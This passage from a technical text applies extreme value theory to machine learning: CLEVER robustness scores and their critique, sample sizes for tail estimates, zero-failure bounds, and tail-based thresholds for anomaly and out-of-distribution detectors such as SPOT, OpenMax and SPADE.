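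The errors must come from unseen cases. The tree's training errors, for example, were all zero, which left nothing to fit. A random forest, which averages many trees, had a typical largest error of 3.6 on training data and 8.7 on validation data.

Forecasts of running times are easier to check, because an analyst can collect more runs. Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan (2024), in *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory*, forecast the longest running times of machine learning systems and compared the forecasts with later runs. They rated the forecasts accurate in 57% of cases for training four common algorithms and in 75% of cases for running three neural network controllers.

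### Estimating an upper limit: CLEVER

Some quantities certainly have a maximum, but its value is unknown. Under a GPD with negative ξ, the maximum is u − σ/ξ. With u = 5, σ = 1, ξ = −0.2 and 200 exceedances, the estimated limit is 10. Varying ξ over its 95% range, with σ adjusted as before, gives limits from 8.7 to 14.7. The limit becomes even less certain as ξ approaches zero.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built a security measure on such an estimate. An attacker can often make an image classifier mislabel an image by changing it very slightly. The size of a successful change, called its distortion, is an upper bound on the smallest change that would work, because a better attack might need less. A defender wants a lower bound, a distortion below which no attack can succeed.

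Calculus provides one. Let g be the classifier's score for the correct label minus its score for the label the attacker wants. The attack succeeds when g falls below zero. If g is 6 for the original image and its gradient is nowhere larger than 12 in the surrounding region, the attacker has to change the image by at least 6/12 = 0.5. The difficulty is to find the largest gradient, since an image may consist of 150,528 numbers and nobody can search every combination of small changes to them. CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, estimates it from random samples:

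1. Draw 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the image.
2. Compute the size of the gradient of g at each point and keep the largest.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima by maximum likelihood, and use its upper limit as the estimate of the largest gradient.
5. Divide g at the original image by this estimate. The result is the CLEVER score, with a maximum of 5.

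This takes 512,000 gradients for one image and one target label. The computation took about 24 minutes for MobileNet, a small network, and 74 minutes for Inception-v3, a larger one, on the graphics card that Weng and colleagues used. They found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score.

### A perfect fit and a broken bound

Weng and colleagues checked the fit by applying a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the maxima for each image. Across 11 networks, 93% to 100% of the images passed at the 5% level. Every image passed for Inception-v3, with all three choices of target label and both measures of distortion.

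That result is too good, because about 5% of images should fail an exact test at this level by chance even if the reverse Weibull were exactly right. As with power laws, standard tables make the test too lenient for a fitted distribution.

Comparing the scores with real attacks was more informative, because if an attack succeeds with a distortion smaller than the CLEVER score, the score cannot be a lower bound. With one strong attack on Inception-v3, this happened for 25% of the images when the target was the least likely label according to the network, 23% when it was a random label and 15% when it was the second most likely label. For the other two large networks, it happened for at most 4% of the images. When distortion was measured as the largest change to any single value in the image, it never happened for these three networks.

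Weng and colleagues point out that the scores for Inception-v3 exceeded the attack's distortion by a fairly small amount. But these percentages are minimum failure rates, because a stronger attack could expose more false bounds and could not make any of the known ones true. The network whose maxima passed the fit test every time also had the most false bounds.

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Weng and colleagues prove that the gradient of a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many values, one for each region into which the units divide the space of images. The maximum of a large enough sample therefore almost always equals the largest of these values, so strictly it has no reverse Weibull limit. A smooth curve may still fit the sampled maxima well, even if the sample missed a tiny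 region with a much steeper gradient.

The high dimensionality of images makes this more likely. In a ball with 150,528 dimensions, practically all the volume lies within 1% of the radius from the surface, so points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 5 are almost all about 5 away from the original image. The attack on Inception-v3 with random target labels succeeded at an average distance of about 0.6, and uniform sampling would essentially never produce a point that close.

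### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that the method fails completely on any vulnerable network whose inputs are first rounded to steps of 1/255. The rounding barely changes the network's behavior, since digital images usually have about this precision anyway, and leaves it just as easy to attack. But the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, and a random point almost never falls exactly on a jump. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, so the CLEVER score takes its maximum value.

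The bound requires a function without jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep, narrow ramp. This makes the function continuous with a finite largest gradient, so the bound applies, but sampling still misses the ramps if they are narrow enough. Suppose the function has a single input and the ramps take up one billionth of each step. The slope on a ramp is then a billion times that of a straight line through the steps, and the chance that at least one of 512,000 random points lands on a ramp is about 0.05%.

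Ordinary computer arithmetic can produce the same effect by accident. A sigmoid unit, whose output levels off for large inputs, can become so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. The user gets no warning and can't tell a robust network from a failed estimate. Goodfellow objects that an estimated bound should not be treated as an actual bound.

### The reply

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) answered in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is a tool for a network's own designers, who know how the network processes an image. Designers who have added a rounding step can apply it when computing the network's output and ignore it when computing gradients, because rounding barely changes the image. Weng and colleagues also calculate the score from the network's raw outputs, which avoids the flat part of a final sigmoid.

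They tested this on DenseNet, a 121-layer network, using 100 images and two steps that hide gradients. One reduced each colour from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. For random target labels, the average score was 0.356 without either step, 0.262 with the colour reduction and 0.278 with compression. Neither step inflated the score, so the correction worked for both.

Weng and colleagues' results remedy the concerns, as they conclude, but only for steps that the evaluator knows about and can replace. The ramp version of the staircase has an ordinary gradient almost everywhere, so the software computes it without an error and nothing prompts the evaluator to look for a substitute. A network might also acquire steep, narrow regions during training, which would leave no separate step to replace.

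A good fit to sampled values is evidence only about the regions that the sampling reaches. This limitation is less serious for the prediction errors in the earlier example. If one case in a billion causes an enormous error, the test set won't contain such a case, but neither will most deployments of a million cases, provided the cases come from the same distribution. An attacker, however, searches for images deliberately, and may need only a few steps to reach a weakness that random sampling would find once in a billion draws.

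## How many failures must be observed

In the earlier worked example, 200 exceedances left the chance of an error above 15 uncertain by a factor of about 26. The standard errors of the Hill and GPD estimates shrink like 1/√k, where k is the number of exceedances, so an analyst can use the precision required for a claim to calculate k, and then the number of failures n.

### Sample sizes from standard errors

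The Hill estimate has a standard error of ξ/√k, where k is the number of exceedances, so its relative error is 1/√k whatever the value of ξ. For 95% confidence that the estimate is within 20% of the truth, 1.96/√k must equal 0.2, so k must be about 96. A margin of 10% requires four times as many exceedances, about 384. If only the largest 5% of failures follow the tail model, the total number of failures observed, n, must be 20 times k.

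The Hill estimate is always positive, so an analyst who wants to test whether ξ is above 0 needs the GPD. When the true ξ is 0, the GPD estimate has a standard error of 1/√k, so a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects ξ = 0 if the estimate exceeds 1.645/√k. When the true ξ is positive, the standard error is (1 + ξ)/√k. For an 80% chance of rejection, the true ξ must lie 0.842 of these standard errors above the cut-off, so

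√k = [1.645 + 0.842 · (1 + ξ)]/ξ

The same reasoning gives the sample size needed for claims about moments. Instead of testing ξ against 0, the analyst tests it against 0.5 to show that the variance is infinite, or against 1 to show that the mean is infinite.

| Goal | Method | True ξ | k | n if the top 5% follow the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate ξ within 20% | Hill | any positive value | 96 | 1,900 |
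| Estimate ξ within 10% | Hill | any positive value | 384 | 7,700 |
| Show that ξ is above 0 | GPD | 0.5 | 34 | 680 |
| Show that ξ is above 0 | GPD | 0.2 | 176 | 3,500 |
| Show that ξ is above 0 | GPD | 0.1 | 661 | 13,200 |
| Show that the variance is infinite | Hill | 0.6 | 176 | 3,500 |
| Show that the variance is infinite | GPD | 0.6 | 1,455 | 29,100 |
| Show that the mean is infinite | Hill | 1.25 | 116 | 2,300 |
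| Show that the mean is infinite | GPD | 1.25 | 430 | 8,600 |

The Hill estimator needs fewer exceedances because it assumes a power law, which may be the very point in dispute.

A 20% margin of error in ξ also leaves considerable uncertainty about the tail. If the true ξ is 0.5, estimates between 0.4 and 0.6 correspond to α between 1.7 and 2.5, a range that includes both finite and infinite variance. Extrapolating from the top 5% to the one-in-a-million level multiplies the threshold by 50,000^ξ, so an error of 0.1 in ξ changes the forecast by a factor of about three.

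The last column counts failures, not trials. If 1% of a chatbot's replies fail, 1,900 failures take about 190,000 replies.

### Why these are lower limits

The calculations assume that the estimates follow a normal distribution around the true ξ. Belzile and Davison warn that with small samples this approximation may be poor and maximum likelihood estimates of the GPD can have a large bias. The figure of 34 exceedances is therefore only a rough guide.

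The calculations also assume that the tail follows the model exactly above the threshold. If the tail only gradually approaches the model, bias limits how much of the data the analyst can use. For Drees's shifted tail with ξ = 0.25, the number of exceedances k used by the Hill estimator can grow only about as fast as n^(1/3), where n is the number of failures. Ignoring constants, 96 exceedances then require about 885,000 failures instead of 1,900. With the GPD, k can grow like n^(2/3), but the same precision requires 2,401 exceedances, and so about 118,000 failures.

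Finding the threshold also takes data. Clauset and colleagues tested their rule for choosing it on simulated data that changed smoothly from an exponential distribution to a power law. The rule worked well when about 1,000 or more observations lay in the power-law part, which means 20,000 failures if that part is the top 5%. They designed this test to be hard, and a sharper change would presumably require fewer observations. Their better-known rule of thumb, about 50 observations, is for estimating the exponent once the threshold is known.

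Dependence reduces the information in each observation. If large failures come in clusters of four near-copies, every k in the table has to be four times larger. The ratio can be much higher in practice. Gerlach and Altmann conservatively estimated that one earthquake in 791 was independent, and at that rate, getting 96 independent earthquakes would require recording about 76,000. They found that methods that assume independence also understate the uncertainty in the fitted parameters, so the analyst can't detect the problem from the standard error.

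Coarse recording also increases the number of failures needed. If an organisation records losses only by order of magnitude and α = 2, 99% of exceedances fall in the lowest range, from the threshold to ten times the threshold. A sample of 96 then has, on average, only about one exceedance above that range. For an exact power law, the analyst needs about 4.6 times as many exceedances as with exact values. The factor is only 1.5 when α = 1, because more of the losses reach the higher ranges. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* reports that ranges in powers of ten can require nearly eight times as large a sample when the density exponent is above 3, which corresponds to a tail index above 2.

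These factors multiply, so with clusters of four, losses recorded by order of magnitude and α = 2, the number of exceedances needed rises from 96 to about 1,800, which requires a sample of about 35,000 failures.

Finer rounding affects the estimate less but can still make a test of fit reject a suitable model. Suppose 10% of 1,000 exceedances are listed at exactly $1 million. The observed cumulative curve jumps by 0.10 at that value, so a smooth fitted curve must miss it by at least 0.05. This exceeds the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit of about 0.043, and the limit for a fitted power law is lower still, so the test rejects the power law because of the rounding. *Tunable robustness in power-law inference* (2023) confirms that rounding to the nearest tenth can make tests reject a power law that otherwise fits the data. It recommends first grouping the data into ranges that widen by a constant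 factor, although wide ranges lose information. Belzile and Davison found that rounding had little effect on the choice of threshold, so grouping is more useful for testing a power law than for fitting a GPD.

### Telling a power law from a lognormal

An analyst who assumes a power law can estimate ξ to within 10% without knowing whether the tail actually follows one. In *On the Controversy over Tailweight of Distributions*, Heyde and Kou (2004) address this problem in finance and telecommunications, where researchers disagreed about whether tails were exponential or power-type. They conclude that the two are surprisingly difficult to distinguish with popular methods, and that distinguishing them clearly requires "particularly large samples".

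Corral and González's test uses the ratio of the standard deviation of the log excesses to their mean, which is 1 for a power law. The table gives the approximate sample size at which this test has an 80% chance of rejecting the power law at the 5% level when the failures are actually lognormal. It applies to a lognormal of any spread, because changing the spread multiplies all the log excesses by the same constant and so leaves the ratio unchanged.

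| Share of failures used | Average ratio | k | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 0.89 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Top 1% | 0.92 | 900 | 90,000 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.94 | 1,700 | 1.7 million |

The sample size needed to detect a false power law grows steeply with the threshold, so an analyst who raises the threshold to reduce bias loses most of the ability to detect one.

In the simulations by Clauset and colleagues, the number of lognormal observations needed to reject a power law also rose with the cut-off. Their likelihood ratio test keeps its error rate low by returning "undecided" when the evidence is weak, as it did for most of their real data sets. The low error rate therefore does not show that the test can find the right distribution.

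Other methods make the opposite trade-off. *Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions* (2024) tested an extreme value method on samples that contained only part of the original data. The method recognised the power laws, but it sometimes misclassified lognormal and stretched exponential (Weibull-type, with a shape parameter below 1) samples as power laws. The paper advises caution when a lognormal with a log-scale standard deviation of 1.3 is a plausible alternative. According to the paper, the method is suitable for separating a power law from an exponential, even with heavily subsampled data. That distinction is easier to make, and favouring a power law over an exponential does not rule out a lognormal.

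### Why a known family needs so little data

A result in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, 2025 Winter Simulation Conference) seems to contradict these large numbers. Estimating p, the chance of exceeding a high level x, to within 10% with 95% confidence takes roughly 480/p observations by simple counting. If the analyst knows that the data come from an exponential or a Pareto distribution, the required number grows only like the square of log(1/p).

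The reason is easiest to see for a Pareto distribution that starts at a known level u. Then

log(1/p) = log(x/u)/ξ

so an error of 1% in ξ changes log(1/p) by about 1%. For p of one in a million, log(1/p) is 13.8, and the error in p is about 14%. In general, keeping p within 10% requires a relative error in ξ of no more than about 0.1/log(1/p). Since that error shrinks like 1/√n, n has to grow like the square of log(1/p). Every observation helps, including the small ones, because they all follow the same formula.

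The table compares the sample size for counting with the sample size that Ahn and colleagues' formula guarantees is enough for an exponential distribution, or for a Pareto distribution with a known starting level.

| p | Counting | Known family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48,000 | 17,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 480,000 | 38,000 |
| 1 in a million | 480 million | 154,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 480 billion | 347,000 |

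For a normal distribution with known variance, the required number grows only like log(1/p). Ahn and colleagues also point out that a 5% chance of a bad estimate may be unacceptable when p is one in a million. A cautious planner who treats every bad estimate as a certain disaster must plan for a risk of about 5%, whatever the estimate of p. Reducing the chance of a bad estimate to one in a million takes only about four times as much data, because the amount of data needed grows logarithmically as that chance shrinks.

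These reductions in sample size no longer hold when the family is in doubt. The sample sizes in the last column limit the error from estimating ξ within the chosen family, but not the error from choosing the wrong family. In the earlier example, where a power law is fitted to the top 5% of lognormal failures, the analyst estimates that 29 failures in a million exceed a level that only one in a million actually exceeds. Collecting more failures narrows the interval around 29 but does not move it towards one.

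Ahn and colleagues give a similar example. For a data set with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2, the estimated chance of exceeding 16.3 is about 4 in a million under a fitted normal distribution and about 1,000 times higher under a fitted GPD.

The GPD is supposed to avoid this problem by covering many families. Ahn and colleagues tested it on data that followed a GPD exactly, with ξ = 0.5, and found that fitting a GPD needed more observations than counting when p was about 1 in a million or larger. They conclude that counting may be the most reliable choice for probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, a range where researchers often use extreme value methods.

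That conclusion depends heavily on how they fitted the GPD. They estimated ξ with an automatic version of the Hill estimator, which is inaccurate for a GPD unless the threshold is high, and they estimated the scale from the sample mean. By the standard large-sample formulas, a maximum likelihood fit to the same data would require about 430,000 observations for p of one in a million, roughly a thousandth of the number required for counting. The comparison is therefore a stronger reason to avoid their estimator than to avoid the GPD.

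In their other, more worrying experiment, they drew data from a density proportional to [log(1 + x)/(1 + x)]³, which has a power-law tail with a slowly changing logarithmic factor. Even with more than a billion observations, no threshold they tried gave an estimate within 10% of the true value when p was about one in a million. A billion observations would contain about 1,000 exceedances of that level, and counting them would give an estimate within about 6% of the true value at 95% confidence. The error comes from bias, which extra data reduce only slowly.

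An analyst with far fewer than 1/p observations must extrapolate. But a developer who can run enough tests to count the failures of interest need not assume anything about the tail.

### How slowly averages settle

Many decisions depend on average harm rather than on ξ. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposes a measure of how slowly an average settles compared with an average of normal data. Let M(n) be the mean absolute deviation of the sum of n independent observations, meaning the average distance between the sum and its expected value. The measure, κ, compares the sum with a single observation:

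κ = 2 − log n / log[M(n)/M(1)]

For normal data, M(n) grows like √n and κ is 0. If M(n) grew in proportion to n, averaging would not reduce the error and κ would be 1. The measure requires a finite mean but not a finite variance.

For stable distributions with α between 1 and 2, the deviation of the sum of n observations grows like n^(1/α), so κ is exactly 2 − α. The typical error of the average is then proportional to n^(1/α − 1). Averaging 30 normal observations multiplies the error by 1/√30, so setting n^(1/α − 1) equal to 1/√30 gives the number of observations needed for the same relative improvement.

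| Distribution | κ | Observations equivalent to 30 normal ones |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 30 |
| Stable, α = 1.8 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Stable, α = 1.5 | 0.5 | 164 |
| Stable, α = 1.2 | 0.8 | 27,000 |
| Stable, α = 1.1 | 0.9 | 133 million |

The number of failures needed rises steeply as α approaches 1, where the mean is no longer finite. An estimate of average harm from a few hundred failures could be reasonable at α = 1.8 and nearly useless at α = 1.2, and the standard errors in the first table show that a few hundred failures can hardly distinguish these two values.

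For most other distributions, κ changes with n. When the variance is finite, κ eventually falls to 0, but it can be well above 0 at typical sample sizes. For Student's t distribution with α = 3, M(2) is exactly 1.5 times M(1), so κ is 0.29 for a sum of two observations.

Taleb's sample sizes are too high, because the formula that converts κ into a number of observations does not follow from the definition. For Student's t with α = 3, Taleb gives 120 observations as the equivalent of 30 normal ones, while direct calculation from M(n) gives 44. The heavy-tailed distribution still requires more observations than the normal one after this correction. A more serious limitation is that the analyst must know the distribution to calculate κ. A sample that happens to contain no very large failures will give too low a value of M(n), making the average look more stable than it is.

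### When the test finds no failures

A developer may run n independent tests and see no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because −log 0.05 is 2.996. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure. A single failure in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

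The trials must be independent and resemble real use. If 3,000 test prompts come from 30 templates, and all prompts from a template succeed or fail together, the developer has only 30 independent trials and an upper limit on the failure rate of about 10%, not 0.1%.

The limit applies only to how often failures happen. A test with no failures gives no severities to fit, so it is equally compatible with every tail of the severity distribution. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. If every failure costs $100, the expected cost is at most about 10 cents per use. But if costs follow a Pareto distribution that starts at $100 with α = 0.8, the expected cost is infinite at any failure rate above zero.

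A developer who records a continuous score for each trial, instead of a pass or fail, can estimate the failure rate even when no trial has failed. The developer fits a GPD to the near misses, which are the highest scores among the passes. The estimate can be far below 3/n, but unlike 3/n, it assumes that the fitted tail remains accurate beyond the largest score in the test.

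## Setting alarm thresholds for unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier trained on 1,000 kinds of object assigns every picture to one of those kinds, even a picture of something else. Researchers call an input unlike the training data out-of-distribution (OOD). To catch such inputs, a developer can add a detector that scores how unusual each input is and rejects those scoring above a threshold.

The detector can raise a false alarm by rejecting a familiar input, or miss an unfamiliar input by accepting it. A raw score, such as a distance of 14.4, does not show how often either error will happen. A tail fitted to the scores of familiar inputs can be used to estimate the share of familiar inputs that would score at least that high, which is the false-alarm rate when the threshold is set at that score.

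### One score and one threshold

The most direct use of this idea is a detector for data that arrive continuously, such as network traffic. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, let the user choose a false-alarm rate q and calculate the threshold from a GPD. Solving the GPD tail formula for the level that a share q of observations exceeds gives

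z = u + (σ/ξ) · [(k/(nq))^ξ − 1]

The method, called SPOT, starts with about 1,000 observations for calibration. It sets u at a high quantile, fits the GPD to the k excesses and computes z. Each new value then falls into one of three ranges:

- Above z, SPOT raises an alarm and leaves the value out of all later fits.
- Between u and z, it adds the excess to the sample, refits the GPD and updates z.
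- Below u, it only increases the count n.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 calibration values exceed u = 5, the fit gives σ = 1 and ξ = 0.2, and the user wants one false alarm in 10,000. The threshold is then 14.4, which could not be found by simple counting from only 1,000 values. With 20 exceedances, ξ has a standard error of 0.27, so the fit could easily have given ξ = 0 instead. The threshold would then be 10.3. If the true ξ were 0.2, that threshold would produce about five times as many false alarms as the user wanted. The estimate of ξ improves as more exceedances arrive.

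Leaving flagged values out of the fit keeps an attack from raising the threshold z. Because some alarms are false, it also discards the largest normal values, which makes the fitted tail slightly too light. If the normal level jumps permanently above z, SPOT flags every new value indefinitely, because none of them enter the fit and the threshold never adjusts.

SPOT assumes that observations are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, but few data streams meet these conditions. Siffer and colleagues therefore offer a second version for drifting data. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) describes this version as subtracting a moving average of recent normal values before applying SPOT. The moving average lets it follow a slow drift, but can also adapt to an attack that builds up slowly, so the attack may go undetected.

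*Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) still applies SPOT, but then multiplies the threshold by an extra factor, so the expected false-alarm rate is no longer the one chosen. In the example above, a factor of 1.2 would reduce false alarms from one in 10,000 to about one in 25,000, but only if the fitted tail is right.

### OpenMax: distances from the class average

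A classifier with many classes needs more than one threshold, because some classes are more varied than others. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, fit a separate tail to each class. Just before its final step, a classifier has one score per class. The usual final step, softmax, converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so it leaves no room for "none of the above". Their replacement, OpenMax, adds an "unknown" class:

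1. For each class, average the score vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances.
3. For a new image, measure its distance from the average of each of the ten top-scoring classes. The fitted Weibull distribution converts each distance into an outlier probability.
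4. Reduce each of these class scores according to its outlier probability, with the largest reduction for the top class, and give the amount removed to the unknown class.
5. Apply softmax to all the scores. Reject the image if the unknown class wins or if the winning probability is too low.

For example, if the top class has a score of 10 and an outlier probability of 0.8, OpenMax multiplies the score by 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. The class keeps 2.8 and the unknown class receives 7.2, which makes "unknown" about 80 times as probable as that class. (The formula printed in the paper uses the chance of a larger distance where the text calls for the chance of a smaller one. Taken literally, it would penalise the most typical images.)

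The outlier probability is calculated from only the largest training distances, so it should not be read as a false-alarm rate. Suppose a class has 1,000 correctly classified training images and the Weibull distribution is fitted to the 20 largest distances. An image near the middle of those 20 gets an outlier probability of about 50%, although about 1% of familiar images lie at least that far out. The outlier probability also differs from the probability that the image is unfamiliar, which would depend on how often unfamiliar images arrive and how their distances are distributed as well.

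Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early image network, with 80,000 images: 50,000 from known classes, 15,000 from unseen classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which people cannot recognise but the network classifies with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, or 4.3% of the total. Half of the unknowns were fooling images, which OpenMax is especially good at rejecting because they raise the score of one class without raising the scores of related classes that normally rise with it. OpenMax does worse on an unseen class that resembles a known one, such as another species of shark.

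The choice of 20 distances came from tuning. With more, OpenMax rejected more unknown images but also more known ones.

### The Extreme Value Machine: margins between classes

OpenMax measures how far a class spreads. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, instead measure how far away the other classes are. For each training point, they take half the distance to each of the nearest points from other classes, which they call margins, and fit a Weibull distribution to these. The probability that a new input at distance D belongs with that training point is

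Ψ = exp[−(D/λ)^κ]

where λ and κ are the fitted scale and shape. The machine assigns the input to the class of the training point with the highest Ψ, or rejects it if even that is below a cut-off δ. To save memory, it drops training points that others of the same class already cover. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this left between 25% and 29% of the points.

Rudd and colleagues derive the Weibull form by applying the theorem for block maxima to negated margins. They concede that the theory offers "no principled means of selecting the tail size". On a data set of letters, tuning led to a tail of the 75 nearest points, or 0.5% of the training data. On ImageNet it led to a tail of 33,998 points, about half of the first training batch. The extreme value theorems do not describe half of a data set, so the Weibull distribution used on ImageNet is just a flexible curve.

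Rudd and colleagues defend the larger value by dividing by the number of features and classes, which they say gives 0.17 in both cases. But the letter model was trained on only 15 classes, and using 15 gives 0.31.

Vignotto and Engelke also object that the Weibull fit fixes the lower bound of the margins at zero, which implies that points from different classes can come arbitrarily close together. If two classes are at least 4 units apart, no margin between them can be below 2, so the assumed bound is wrong. They also argue that the fit relies on the wrong theorem. The nearest points in a single sample are exceedances over a threshold, so their limiting distribution is the GPD, while the Weibull form describes the minima of many separate blocks. Finally, they object that Rudd and colleagues give no way to choose δ for a desired false-alarm rate.

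Their most important objection is that the machine assumes unknown classes are arranged like known ones, although the distance between two known classes gives no information about where a third may appear. Suppose all the points of class A lie within 1 unit of each other and the nearest other class is 100 units away. The margins are then about 50, and a fit might give λ = 50 and κ = 5. A new input 30 units from A gets a Ψ of 0.93, so the machine accepts it as a member of A, even though it is at least 30 times as far from A as any two members are from each other.

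Vignotto and Engelke demonstrated the problem with three known classes and one unknown class in two dimensions. The unknown class was clearly separate, but closer to one known class than the known classes were to each other. They measured performance by the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. The Extreme Value Machine reached 85.3%, while the two methods they propose reached 99.7% and 99.9%. They designed the example to expose this weakness, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is. Because an unknown class can be this close to a known one, they also warn against tuning a detector by treating some known classes as unknown, which is how Rudd and colleagues chose their settings.

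### Why ξ equals −1/d

The first of the two methods, the GPD classifier, uses only the distances from the new input to the training points. If the input lies inside the region that the data occupy, the chance that a random training point falls within a small distance r is roughly the local density times the volume of a ball of radius r. In d dimensions that volume is proportional to r^d, so among the points within a small distance u,

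P(D < r, given D < u) ≈ (r/u)^d

Among these points, the negated distance exceeds −u by more than y with probability (1 − y/u)^d, so the excess follows a GPD with shape ξ = −1/d and scale σ = u/d.

So ξ is −0.5 for data with two features and about −0.06 for data with 16, at every point inside the data where the density is smooth and positive. Elsewhere ξ describes how quickly large failures become rare, but here it depends only on the number of dimensions. It is the same whether an error would be harmless or fatal, so a strongly negative value does not mean that a system is safe. Engelke and colleagues add that the relevant d is the intrinsic dimension, meaning the number of independent directions in which the data vary. If 4,096 image features vary in only 20 such directions, ξ is −0.05.

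To detect unfamiliar inputs, Vignotto and Engelke average the log ratio of each of the k smallest distances to the (k+1)th smallest. This is the Hill estimator applied to 1/D, where D is the distance, with its sign reversed. The table shows the calculation for two features and k = 4. In the right half, every distance is 10 larger, as if the input had moved well away from the data.

| Distance | Log ratio to 2.24 | Distance plus 10 | Log ratio to 12.24 |
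|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.80 | 11.00 | −0.11 |
| 1.41 | −0.46 | 11.41 | −0.07 |
| 1.73 | −0.26 | 11.73 | −0.04 |
| 2.00 | −0.11 | 12.00 | −0.02 |
| Average | −0.41 | | −0.06 |

The average is near −1/d = −0.5 inside the data and near zero outside it, where Vignotto and Engelke prove that it converges to zero as the sample grows. The test relies on the Hill estimator's sensitivity to an added constant, which is a nuisance when measuring losses. The formula assumes a lower limit of zero, which no longer applies outside the data, so the value near zero there is not an estimate of ξ.

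An input can pass this test and still lie where familiar data are extremely sparse. The classifier therefore also estimates the radius around the input that would contain a fraction 1/n of the training distribution, and rejects the input if that radius is unusually large. It sets both cut-offs by treating each training point in turn as a new input and choosing levels that reject at most a fraction α of these points. This avoids relying on the theoretical value −1/d, which is useful when the intrinsic dimension d is unknown.

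The second method, the GEV classifier, is simpler. It finds each training point's distance to its nearest neighbour and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the negated distances. It rejects a new input if the negated distance to its nearest training point is below the α-quantile of the fitted distribution.

On real data the advantage was smaller. Vignotto and Engelke trained detectors on healthy patients' thyroid measurements and treated 250 sick patients as unfamiliar. The GPD classifier had an AUROC of 93.1% and the GEV classifier 89.7%, compared with 91.2% for a standard method without a tail model. They used the test results to choose the best settings for the GPD classifier and the standard method, so those two figures are somewhat optimistic.

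### Does the tail model improve detection?

The AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks inputs. Using a single fitted tail to convert a single score into a probability does not reorder the inputs, so it cannot raise the AUROC. It can lower the AUROC slightly if the fitted ξ is negative, because every score beyond the estimated limit then gets the same probability of zero. A tail model can improve the ranking only when it puts different scores on a common scale, as OpenMax does by fitting each class separately.

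*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 detection methods under the same conditions. The table gives the AUROC in percent for OpenMax and for the simplest alternative, which rejects an image if its highest softmax probability is low. "Near" images resemble the training data or are hard to detect for other reasons, and "far" images are easier to detect.

| Training data | OpenMax, near | Softmax, near | OpenMax, far | Softmax, far |
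|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 89.6 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4 | 80.3 | 79.5 | 77.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | 80.3 | 83.3 | 90.2 | 90.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | 74.8 | 76.0 | 89.3 | 85.2 |

OpenMax did worse on near images in all four cases. Its clearest gain was on far images for ImageNet-1K, but several methods without a tail model did better there, including one that reached 95.7%. No method was best in every case. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the tail model, because OpenMax uses distances as well as a Weibull fit.

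A later experiment comes closer to isolating it. Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, introduce a method called SPADE. It measures an image's distance to its k-th nearest training image of the same class, using the network's internal representation, and fits a GPD to the large distances in each class. They compared it with a nearest-neighbour detector that uses such distances directly, without a tail model or separate classes. For a network trained on ImageNet-1K, the AUROCs were:

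| Unfamiliar images | Plain distance | SPADE |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 62.8 | 61.9 |
| NINCO (near) | 79.3 | 78.0 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 84.6 | 85.3 |
| Textures (far) | 96.1 | 95.9 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 86.4 | 85.8 |

SPADE's tail model gave a slightly lower AUROC than the plain distance method on four of the five datasets. Atienza and colleagues suggest that this is because each fit uses only one class, and so has ten to a hundred times less data. But when they kept only a small part of the CIFAR-100 training set, SPADE remained stable while the plain distance method became much worse.

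The paper's description of ξ mistakenly assigns the exponential tail and the Gumbel distribution to ξ = 1. Under the standard convention, which the paper's formulas use, both belong to ξ = 0. A reader who followed the description would mistake a power law for an exponential tail.

### What SPADE guarantees

The word "provably" in the title refers to a theorem about adversarial images, which an attacker makes by slightly altering real images. Suppose the attacker alters a training image of class A until the network classifies it as class B. To avoid rejection, the altered image must also be close to training images of class B in the network's internal representation. If the two classes are far apart in that representation, and small changes to an image move it only a short distance there, the attacker has to make a large change.

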